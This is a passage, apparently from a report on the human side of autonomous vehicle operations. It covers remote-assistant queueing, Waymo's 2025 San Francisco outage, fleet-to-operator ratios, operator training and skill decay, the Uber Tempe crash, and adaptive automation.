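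*WT* includes both the time a vehicle queues while the operator helps another and the time it is in trouble without the operator realising. The formula suits unnoticed trouble better. An operator with 5.5 vehicles on this 11-minute cycle spends 5.5 minutes helping them and has the rest free, which makes sense if they lose that time by failing to notice problems. When a vehicle queues, however, the operator is already working on another one, so the formula in effect counts the same minute twice. If vehicles can queue safely, the formula may therefore underestimate how many one person can serve. Waiting also grows with the number of vehicles, so a wait measured with four aircraft cannot be applied directly to a fleet of ten.

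Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each of 12 participants supervised four drones, which flew themselves along planned routes. The participants had to change the plans when threats or targets changed, and most of them also had to arm and fire the weapons. They worked with one of four displays:

- a table of targets and times
- a colour-coded timeline of the same information
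- a timeline with software that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule
- a timeline with software that armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Each participant did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. The average wait was 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out and sent an instruction (which the formula counts as interaction time), 35.0 seconds for queuing and 263.7 seconds for problems the operator had not noticed. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

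In the busier sessions, adding the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% even when the software fired automatically. Unexpectedly, operators whose software recommended schedule changes became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed problems as they happened. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling their four drones.

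Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The researchers also inferred that an operator had missed a problem whenever one existed and the operator was doing nothing, but the operator might have stopped to think. Earlier simulations they cite found that one operator could control from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles. Such wide ranges are a good reason to measure fan-out for the particular vehicle and task.

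Remote assistants avoid most of the delay caused by not noticing that a vehicle needs help, because the vehicle sends them a request. This is a large part of why a company can assign an assistant many more vehicles than a supervisor could follow. The arrangement works only if the software detects when the vehicle needs help, and assistants can still receive more requests than they can answer.

### Dispatchers with too much or too little to do

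Operators can also have too little work. *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020), a study with US Department of Transportation funding, estimated the risks of too much and too little work for a regional road dispatcher in North Carolina, who works for a public authority and deals with crashes, fallen cargo, maintenance and message signs along a toll road.

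The researchers interviewed people who do or manage this work, and recorded how often each task comes up, how long it takes and how long it can wait. They then simulated an eight-hour shift 2,000 times and adjusted the model until dispatchers thought it was realistic. Finally, they added automated vehicles, which needed four or five interactions a day, plus a brief check on truck convoys three times an hour. No public data existed for these new tasks, so their frequencies are estimates.

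Earlier research suggests that people perform worse if they are busy for more than 70% of the time over a long period, and become bored and distracted below 30%. The simulation gave these averages for normal operations:

| Arrangement | Share of shift spent busy |
|---|---|
| One dispatcher, no automated vehicles | 76% |
| One dispatcher, with automated vehicles | 82% |
| One dispatcher, if overcautious vehicles triple the new work | 93% |
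| Two dispatchers sharing all tasks, with automated vehicles | 54% each |
| Two dispatchers, one handling only automated vehicles | 76% and 15% |

Cummings and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles would probably overload a single dispatcher even on a normal day. That is true of this centre, but its dispatcher was already over the 70% limit before the vehicles arrived, and the vehicles added only six percentage points. A less busy centre might have stayed under the limit.

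A specialist hired to handle only the automated vehicles would be busy for 15% of a normal shift and only 20% of an emergency one, while the original dispatcher remained overloaded. Sharing the tasks brings both people between the two limits. Their 54% is more than half of 82% because they also spend time coordinating. Sharing also leaves them some capacity for a difficult shift, although in some simulated shifts even the two-person teams were busy the whole time.

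### Why a pool of remote assistants is a queue

Fan-out describes one operator with their own set of vehicles. Robotaxi companies can instead let any free assistant answer any vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles. Requests that arrive when all the assistants are busy wait in a queue, as in a call centre. Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, applied the same approach to sharing military drone operators.

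Sharing makes a big difference to waiting times. Suppose that requests come at random, take 20 seconds each on average, and keep an assistant busy for 90% of the time. According to standard queueing theory, the average wait for an assistant who works alone is

20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 180 seconds.

If 70 equally busy assistants share the requests, the average wait is less than one second because someone is nearly always about to finish. A large pool can therefore answer quickly with few spare assistants, which would be impossible if each assistant had their own set of vehicles.

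This advantage depends on the requests being independent. One car may need help getting past a delivery van while another, across town, needs help with a traffic cone, so some cars need attention at times when others do not. When the same event affects every car, the requests no longer average out.

An illustrative example shows how quickly this happens. The fleet of 3,000 vehicles and the 70 assistants on duty are Waymo's approximate worldwide figures for February 2026, but the 20 seconds per request is an assumption. Each assistant can answer 180 requests an hour, so the pool can answer

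70 × 180 = 12,600 requests an hour, or 4.2 per vehicle.

That leaves no time for a pause. If the company keeps its assistants within the 70% limit, the figure falls to 8,820 an hour, or about 2.9 per vehicle.

If every vehicle asks one question within the same five minutes, the pool answers 1,050 and leaves 1,950 vehicles waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, the assistants need another nine minutes to answer the rest. Spread over an hour, the same 3,000 requests would use less than a quarter of the pool's capacity. The company would need 200 assistants on duty to answer them all within five minutes, and most of those assistants would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

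### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and some Waymo cars stalled. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but may ask a remote assistant to confirm before the car proceeds. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Press accounts instead attributed the stalled cars to confusion over the dark lights.

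In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for assistance rose well above the usual volume and assistants took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

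Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to confuse stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Its count of 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage.

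The delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks many more went unreported because its staff had more urgent work. One stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars already stuck in traffic still had to get out.

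The outage also overloaded a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The city's emergency line was taking about 40% more calls than on an average day, so the city needed those dispatchers elsewhere. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, a day with no such outage, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

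A surge of requests probably doesn't explain everything that happened. Firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car that was in the way, more than two hours before Waymo noticed unusual demand. The example's figures also don't fit the evening well. If about 70 assistants were on duty in December too, and each request took 20 seconds, they could have handled one request from each of the 829 cars in about four minutes, and one for every dark signal the cars crossed all day in 33 minutes. Either the requests took much longer than 20 seconds, the same cars sent repeated requests, or far fewer assistants were free.

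Some cars may also have been unable to reach an assistant. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo, although Waymo did not mention this in its answer to the regulator. Adding assistants would not help cars that have no connection.

The order in which assistants answered requests may also have mattered. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first. Assistants who take requests in order of arrival may tell a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

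Outside experts mostly blamed the company's preparation. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not appear to be at fault. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require companies to have backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Koopman argues in the same article that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. This is sensible because a company that doubles both its fleet and its number of assistants can keep ordinary waiting times the same and still have twice as many cars stalled on the street when the power fails.

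Waymo has responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars the context to cross more dark junctions without asking. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests so that staff can act sooner. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment out of caution and is now adjusting them to its current scale.

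Removing unnecessary questions costs much less than keeping 200 assistants on duty, and it works even if the mobile network is down. But the confirmations were also a safety check. If the software sometimes misjudges a dark junction, no one will now be checking its decision, at a time when other drivers are behaving unpredictably. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, though Waymo has not published how many involved a human answer.

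Major public events can affect many cars at once, as power failures do. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor called for statewide standards for major events as well as emergencies.

### What the fleet ratios measure

Companies and analysts often summarise all this as the number of vehicles per remote operator. Waymo's ratio comes from figures it has published. The ratios for the Chinese companies WeRide and Pony AI come from Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, which cites a newsletter's account of what the companies told investors.

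| Company | Vehicles per operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 43 | 3,000 vehicles divided by about 70 assistants on duty |
| WeRide | 40 | Company figure for 2025, as Elektroniktidningen reports it; 10 a year earlier |
| Pony AI | 20 | As Elektroniktidningen reports it |

Waymo's assistants may not be looking at any car between requests, so the table's figure of 43 cars per person does not necessarily mean that one person watches 43 cars. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment did have to keep watch, and they often missed problems when they had only four vehicles.

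Waymo's ratio also divides the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, by the staff on duty. The company says its cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. At an average of 15 mph, which is a guess for city driving, each car would be on the road for just under 13 hours a day. There would then be an average of about 23 moving cars per assistant. The 70 assistants also include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services, whose members may spend a long time on one incident.

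The more serious gap is that the ratio leaves out the request rate. Suppose again that each request takes 20 seconds. If each of the 43 vehicles asks once an hour, an assistant is busy 24% of the time and at risk of boredom. If each asks three times an hour, the assistant is busy 72% of the time and slightly overloaded, even though the ratio is the same. A company could also raise its ratio by letting vehicles wait longer for an answer. Investors might welcome the higher ratio because it lowers costs.

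WeRide's increase from 10 to 40 vehicles per operator could therefore reflect better software, easier routes, longer waits or some of each. In Saudi Arabia the company has one operator for every three vehicles, a difference that a worldwide average would hide. Elektroniktidningen gives no reason for it, but WeRide presumably needs more staff where its service is newer or the authorities are more cautious.

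To judge whether a fleet has enough remote staff, a regulator would need to know how many requests each vehicle makes per hour, how long each request takes to handle, and how long vehicles wait at the busiest times. Companies have been reluctant to release such figures. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo at first declined to tell California officials how many cars had stalled in the outage, citing trade secrets, but released the number of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives still would not give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although the company had published both numbers on its blog two weeks before. SFMTA says it still has no access to the detailed reports of where the cars stopped and for how long, which it wants for planning emergency routes.

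## Operator training and experience: what they can and cannot support

Having enough operators on duty helps only if they can do the job. When a company says its operators are trained, it could mean several things. It may have taught them the manual task, such as steering round an obstacle or landing a drone. It may have taught them how the automation behaves and fails, or given them practice at supervising a machine that nearly always works. People can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a truck driver with 20 years' experience may not know that the software stops detecting lane markings when the sun is low.

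| Role | Manual skill | Knowledge of the automation | Practice at supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the vehicle | Needed at any moment, without warning | Above all, what it fails to detect | Needed for hours at a time |
| Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | Needed after an alert | When it will hand over, and how a malfunction looks | Little |
| Remote driver | Needed, through cameras and with a delay | When and how control changes hands | Little |
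| Remote assistant | None, beyond a driver's understanding of traffic | What the vehicle will do with each answer | None, if the assistant only answers requests |
| Dispatcher | None | Which roads and weather it can cope with | Some, across the fleet |

A driving licence covers only manual skill and the rules of the road. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise throughout. They found that 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Professional training can also teach the wrong lesson about automation, as when the US Army taught its Patriot missile crews to trust the system.

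### Why better automation can demand more training

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial plants. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate what they can, and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Skills fade when people don't use them. Hand movements lose their timing, and knowledge that nobody has needed for months is slow to come back. An expert who has watched a machine for years may therefore take over as a beginner.
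3. Someone who has only been watching also has a poor picture of what is going on at that moment, and must build one before acting.
4. Automation tends to fail when something unusual has happened, so the operator takes over in conditions that are harder than average.
5. The operator therefore needs more skill than someone who does the whole job by hand, but gets far less practice.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". A company that still relies on people to step in may therefore need to spend more on training, not less, as its software improves.

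Taking over is much harder in some vehicles than in others. A Level 2 driver may have to take over during a skid with no warning. The remote assistant for our truck deals with a stationary vehicle in an unfamiliar scene, which requires less speed but just as much understanding. The argument is much weaker for a vehicle that can always reach a safe stop by itself, because the operator's lack of practice then causes delays more often than deaths.

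Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on skills they had gained by running it by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Aurora is still at that early stage. Interiano told Markey that the company had retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as remote assistants. If driverless trucks succeed, there will be fewer people with that driving experience to hire.

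Her remedies were to have operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training to teach general ways of working out what is wrong instead of a fixed response to each known fault.

### How quickly skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on how skills decline without practice. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, that is worse than about 92% of people performed at the end of training. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

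Many of the people in such studies had only just learned the task, and professionals with thousands of hours of experience should retain more skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying manually requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising a failed instrument. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots retain these abilities only if they keep following the flight mentally while the automation is flying.

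*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) gives more cause for concern about manual flying skill. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible if hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but stays good enough to land the aircraft, while the ability to work out what is happening can fail completely.

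A remote assistant for road vehicles does little besides work out what is happening, and this skill may fade faster without practice than the skill of driving. For example, an assistant who has not seen a flagger or a hand-signalling police officer for a year may be rustier than a driver who has not changed lanes for a year. There is little direct evidence on this because the job is so new.

### What training changes

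Drivers take over faster with practice, as Zhang and colleagues found. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016), in *Fully Automated Driving*, gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with an automated car in a simulator, then an emergency in which they had to take back control. Among drivers given simple practice, those who trusted the automation most were the slowest to respond, but this link disappeared with elaborate practice. This suggests that fuller practice protects drivers against their own overconfidence, though it does not by itself show that they respond faster on average.

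Practice with automation that goes wrong seems particularly useful. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. During training, the software gave only some of them wrong diagnoses. Those people later checked more of the evidence than the others did before accepting the software's advice, but they still did not check everything they needed to.

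Ordinary driving experience helps too. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) found that experienced drivers regained situation awareness sooner than inexperienced ones after a Level 3 car handed control back. In a simulator study by Larsson, Kircher and Andersson Hultgren (2014), drivers who already used adaptive cruise control braked sooner when a car cut in than drivers new to it, although automation still slowed responses compared with manual driving.

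These results are encouraging for course designers, but researchers mostly tested people soon after training, so the results don't show how much of the benefit would last through a year of uneventful motorway driving.

### What training does not cure

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on people who check automation too little (complacency) or follow its advice without looking for evidence against it (automation bias). They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues is one of the more hopeful results in this literature.

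Much of the evidence comes from a set-up that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants steered a cursor and managed fuel tanks by hand while software watched a set of engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the software missed a fault, which the participant was supposed to catch. Participants caught 82% of these misses when the software's reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the faults were detectable, and those with other tasks missed them because they were looking elsewhere.

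Neville Moray, another researcher on human attention, objected to calling this complacency. If a machine rarely fails, it makes sense to look at it only occasionally, and someone who looks as often as its record justifies will still miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that real people look less. This is a fair criticism of the word, but it also means the practical problem is worse, because no course can train people to catch every failure if even an ideal operator with several tasks would miss some.

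Rare problems are also harder to catch, even for specialists doing the task they trained for. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave radiologists breast X-rays with known results. When half of the cases in a batch had cancer, the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers. When the researchers mixed the same cases into routine screening, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30%. A supervisor watching a self-driving car for mistakes is looking for something even rarer, and has to spot it while the car is moving.

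Attention also declines over time. In a wartime study, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, found the same decline in people watching for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, participants noticed fewer hazards and took longer to notice them. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

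Experience with a system can even make people worse at supervising it. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars with partial automation to 20 drivers for four weeks. By the end, those using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They had learned over a month without trouble that they could do this without consequences.

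Giving a supervisor fewer vehicles to watch does not always improve performance. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on driverless vehicles, summarises a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people supervised several automated vehicles from a desk. They did best with about five vehicles, and when they had only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and take over needlessly.

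### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber's software was driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the radar detected her. The software then kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.
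- 1.2 seconds before, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real ones.
- 0.2 seconds before, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car.
- The operator, who had been looking down, looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it.

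At 45 mph (20 metres a second), braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 29 metres to stop, so an operator watching the road would have had to start braking 1.4 seconds before the impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

The operator had completed Uber's training and driven that route more than 70 times, but the NTSB found that she spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. It concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her distraction by her phone.

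Until October 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a computer. Uber then removed the second operator and had the person behind the wheel record events on a tablet. This gave the remaining operator an official reason to look away from the road and left no colleague in the car to see her using a phone. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB found that removing the second operator made the effects of this poor oversight worse. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture.

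Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations with that system working, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17. Better operator training would probably not have done as much. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and began monitoring them in real time.

Only the operator faced legal consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since she could have braked and chose to look at her phone. But Uber had designed a job that people reliably do badly, and it hardly checked how she was doing it.

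Rules about who may supervise a test car mostly don't address this. California's 2018 regulations took effect two weeks after the crash. They require test drivers to have training, three years' driving experience, no more than one penalty point and no drink-driving offence in the past ten years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). These checks keep out bad drivers, but they can't predict whether a good driver will still be watching the road after three uneventful hours.

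### How companies train remote assistants

Remote assistants, who only answer requests, escape the worst of this problem. What they need is knowledge, judgement and familiarity with their tools, which are much easier to teach. The companies' replies to Markey describe how they go about it:

| Company | Before handling live requests | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations built from recorded events, supervised live work, and a certification test for each type of request | Recertification every six months, monthly coaching, immediate decertification after mistakes |
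| Motional | About 60 days of classroom teaching, closed-course practice and closely supervised work | Regular training, including on new situations |
| May Mobility | A bootcamp lasting several days, simulations, scored assessments, then supervised work with real vehicles, first off public roads and then on them | Managers watch live shifts and turn mishandled requests into simulations |
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | Performance measures, and investigation of errors |
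| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases that a team lead must pass | Random audits, with removal from duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap |

The courses look sensible, and several include the practice with realistic cases that the experiments support. But only Motional gives a total length, and none of the five companies reports how many candidates fail or how often qualified assistants give wrong answers. Waymo measures its agents' correctness, so it must have figures for wrong answers. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether 60 days of training produces better answers than a bootcamp and some supervised shifts.

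Tesla's behind-the-wheel training makes sense because its staff may occasionally have to drive a car remotely. Doing that well also takes practice with the camera view and the delay, but Tesla does not describe such practice separately. Waymo has a somewhat similar tool for a car stuck in a lane of a fast road, which lets a specially trained agent move the car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. This is an example of Bainbridge's problem, because the agent's skill comes entirely from the course and the first real use will be in fast traffic.

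Waymo's certification scheme deals with part of the problem by concentrating practice. Agents can use only the tools they are certified for, and the senior team that handles emergencies works entirely in the United States. Suppose a fleet has 60 collisions a year. If 120 agents share them, each handles one every two years, and most will have forgotten the details by the next. If a team of 12 handles them all, each member gets five a year. But a small team is easier to overwhelm, because its specialists can't call on the general pool when several emergencies happen at once.

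Recertification every six months should help with skill decay, though Waymo does not explain how it chose that interval. The right interval depends on the task. An agent who checks whether cabins are clean practices all day and hardly needs retesting, but one who may have to handle a crash in a tunnel could use a monthly rehearsal.

The companies also differ on working hours. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with lunch and other breaks away from the desk. Answering occasional requests is less tiring than continuous monitoring, but assistants still need to be alert to interpret an unusual scene at four in the morning. Aurora trains its staff to manage fatigue and lets them report it without penalty, which is useful, although people often misjudge how tired they are.

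### Whether remote assistants need a local licence

On 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026), Senator Markey called this a safety issue, partly because the agents might not know American roads. Waymo later told him that about half of its agents work there. Those agents hold Philippine driving licences.

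The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that anyone who meaningfully influences a vehicle on American roads should have passed an American driving test, because the rules differ between countries. It found no other company with a policy like Waymo's, which allows agents to work from overseas. Waymo replied that its agents never drive the cars. It also said it trains the overseas agents in local road rules, requires them to have good English and a clean driving record, and does not assign them emergencies.

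A driving test establishes that someone can handle a car and knows the rules. A remote assistant needs only to know the rules, and an employer's exam can test that more thoroughly than a state's by asking about the exact streets and signals that its cars encounter. Motional seems to accept this distinction. Markey's office notes that all of Motional's assistants hold US licences except for a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability, which presumably does not affect their understanding of traffic. The better argument for requiring a licence is that the state sets the test and gains nothing by passing people. Waymo writes and marks its own exam, although it hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit the programme in 2025.

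The one well-documented error is weak evidence for either side. According to the NTSB, the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so working in the United States did not prevent the error. The NTSB has not said publicly whether that agent had a US licence. A real test, which only Waymo could run, would compare error rates between its American and Philippine agents on the same types of request.

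As it stood in June 2026, California's bill SB 1246 would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to hold a Californian licence. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called this an arbitrary restriction. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation pointed out that it would exclude Americans who live in other states, and that assistants do no driving. The governor signed the bill in September. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the licence rule in the final law applies to remote drivers, who must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California from July 2028.

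A federal bill on commercial vehicles, which a House committee approved in May 2026, draws a similar line. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that it would require a commercial licence for remote drivers, for people who must be ready to take over, and for remote assistants who perform part of the driving task. It would also count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time under the limits on working hours. The working-hours rule is probably a better use of the law than the licence rule, because people's attention fades quickly when they watch a machine that works.

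### Whether to train the person or change the role

When operators fail at a job, the company can train them better or give them a different job. Training helps if they failed because they didn't know enough. An assistant who misreads a worker's torch signals at a road closure can learn from recordings of other flaggers, and will probably do better next time. More training is unlikely to help a supervisor who failed because they were looking at a phone, since they already knew what to do.

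For supervisors, changing the job is more promising than training. A company can shorten shifts, put a second person in the car, remove secondary tasks or use a camera to monitor where the supervisor is looking. It can also build the vehicle to brake without the supervisor's input. Carmakers have even more reason to make such changes, because they can't send every buyer on a course, and a buyer who took one could still become inattentive over months of uneventful driving.

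Companies can also expose operators to rare events more often by adding test cases to their normal work. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners find something often enough to keep looking. A robotaxi company could give its assistants recorded requests with known answers among their normal ones, which would keep them in practice and measure their error rate. It could not do the same for a supervisor on a public road, because staging a real failure there would endanger people.

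Some jobs need more reliability than any individual can provide, however well trained. In the earlier school-bus example, a car could safely rely on a single "No" only if agents were wrong no more than about once in 4,000 answers. Training that cut their errors from one in 20 to one in 100 would be excellent, but the error rate would still be 40 times too high. If the car had to wait until two of these better-trained agents agreed, both would be wrong about once in 10,000 times, if their mistakes were independent. But two agents watching the same stuttering video might well make the same mistake, in which case the company should spend its money on improving the camera link.

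## Changing the division while the vehicle is operating

Training and job design both rely on a job staying much the same from hour to hour, but our truck can drive uneventfully for hours and then spend ten minutes at a road closure where almost nothing is routine. A remote assistant who had to approve every manoeuvre would spend most of the night approving lane changes on an empty road, while if the assistant approved nothing, the truck would have to find its own way along the hard shoulder at the closure.

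Airline crews deal with this by changing the division several times in each flight. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains that pilots usually control both the aircraft's direction and its vertical path during take-off. They may let the automation handle the vertical path in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. If engineers had to fix the division in advance, they would have to automate neither function, one, or both for the whole flight, and none of these designs would be practical.

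### Who makes the switch

An autopilot is what Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, calls adaptable automation, because the pilot decides how much to hand over and when. In adaptive automation, the system changes the division itself, using criteria that its designers chose. For example, an adaptive car would turn on lane centring when the driver's eyelids droop, instead of leaving the driver to turn it on.

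A division can also change without adapting to anyone's needs. Inagaki describes a crew preparing for an automatic landing when the wind shifts. Air traffic control sends them to a runway that isn't equipped for automatic landings, so they have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. Their workload rises just when they have the least time. A Level 3 car does something similar to its driver if it hands back control at the start of complicated roadworks because its software cannot handle them.

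The main argument for letting operators change the division themselves is that the change won't surprise them. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, objected that someone with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task without it. The early laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews support both sides. In one, people managed their tasks more efficiently if they decided for themselves when to use automation. Others found that switching by the computer might work better when workload changed abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to turn the automation on when they should. Adaptable automation therefore seems least reliable for the operators who need help most, those who are exhausted or suddenly overloaded.

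### What can trigger a switch

The simplest trigger is a critical event. Designers list the events that they expect to overload operators, and the system reallocates work when it detects one. When our truck stops at a closure, for example, the control-room software could send all other requests to the remote assistant's colleagues. Aegis, a naval combat system, uses a small set of such rules. Its modes range from full manual control, through one in which the operator must press the fire button, to one that defends the ship without waiting for anybody. Designers have to anticipate the events, however, and the rules ignore how the operator is coping, so an overwhelmed newcomer gets no more help than a calm veteran.

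A system can instead measure performance, such as how many changes on a map the operator notices, and step in when the score falls below a threshold. By then the operator has already made mistakes, and a score based on a few events is unreliable. Suppose the software checks four events and helps anyone who notices fewer than two. An operator who notices 60% of events in the long run would get unnecessary help about 18% of the time. One who notices only 30% would not get needed help about 35% of the time. Checking more events would reduce both errors but delay the help. Kaber and Riley (1999), whose work Inagaki summarises, used declining performance on a less important task as an early warning about the main one. A robotaxi company could similarly monitor how long its assistants take to answer easy requests.

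Physiological signs, such as heart rate and pupil size, are useful for monitoring supervisors, who may go an hour without touching a control and so give the software no performance to measure. The software compares the readings with an overload threshold, preferably one set for that person. But pupils also widen in dim light, and exercise can raise heart rate. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, therefore combines physiological and behavioural data to estimate workload. Some operators will also object to wearing sensors for a whole shift.

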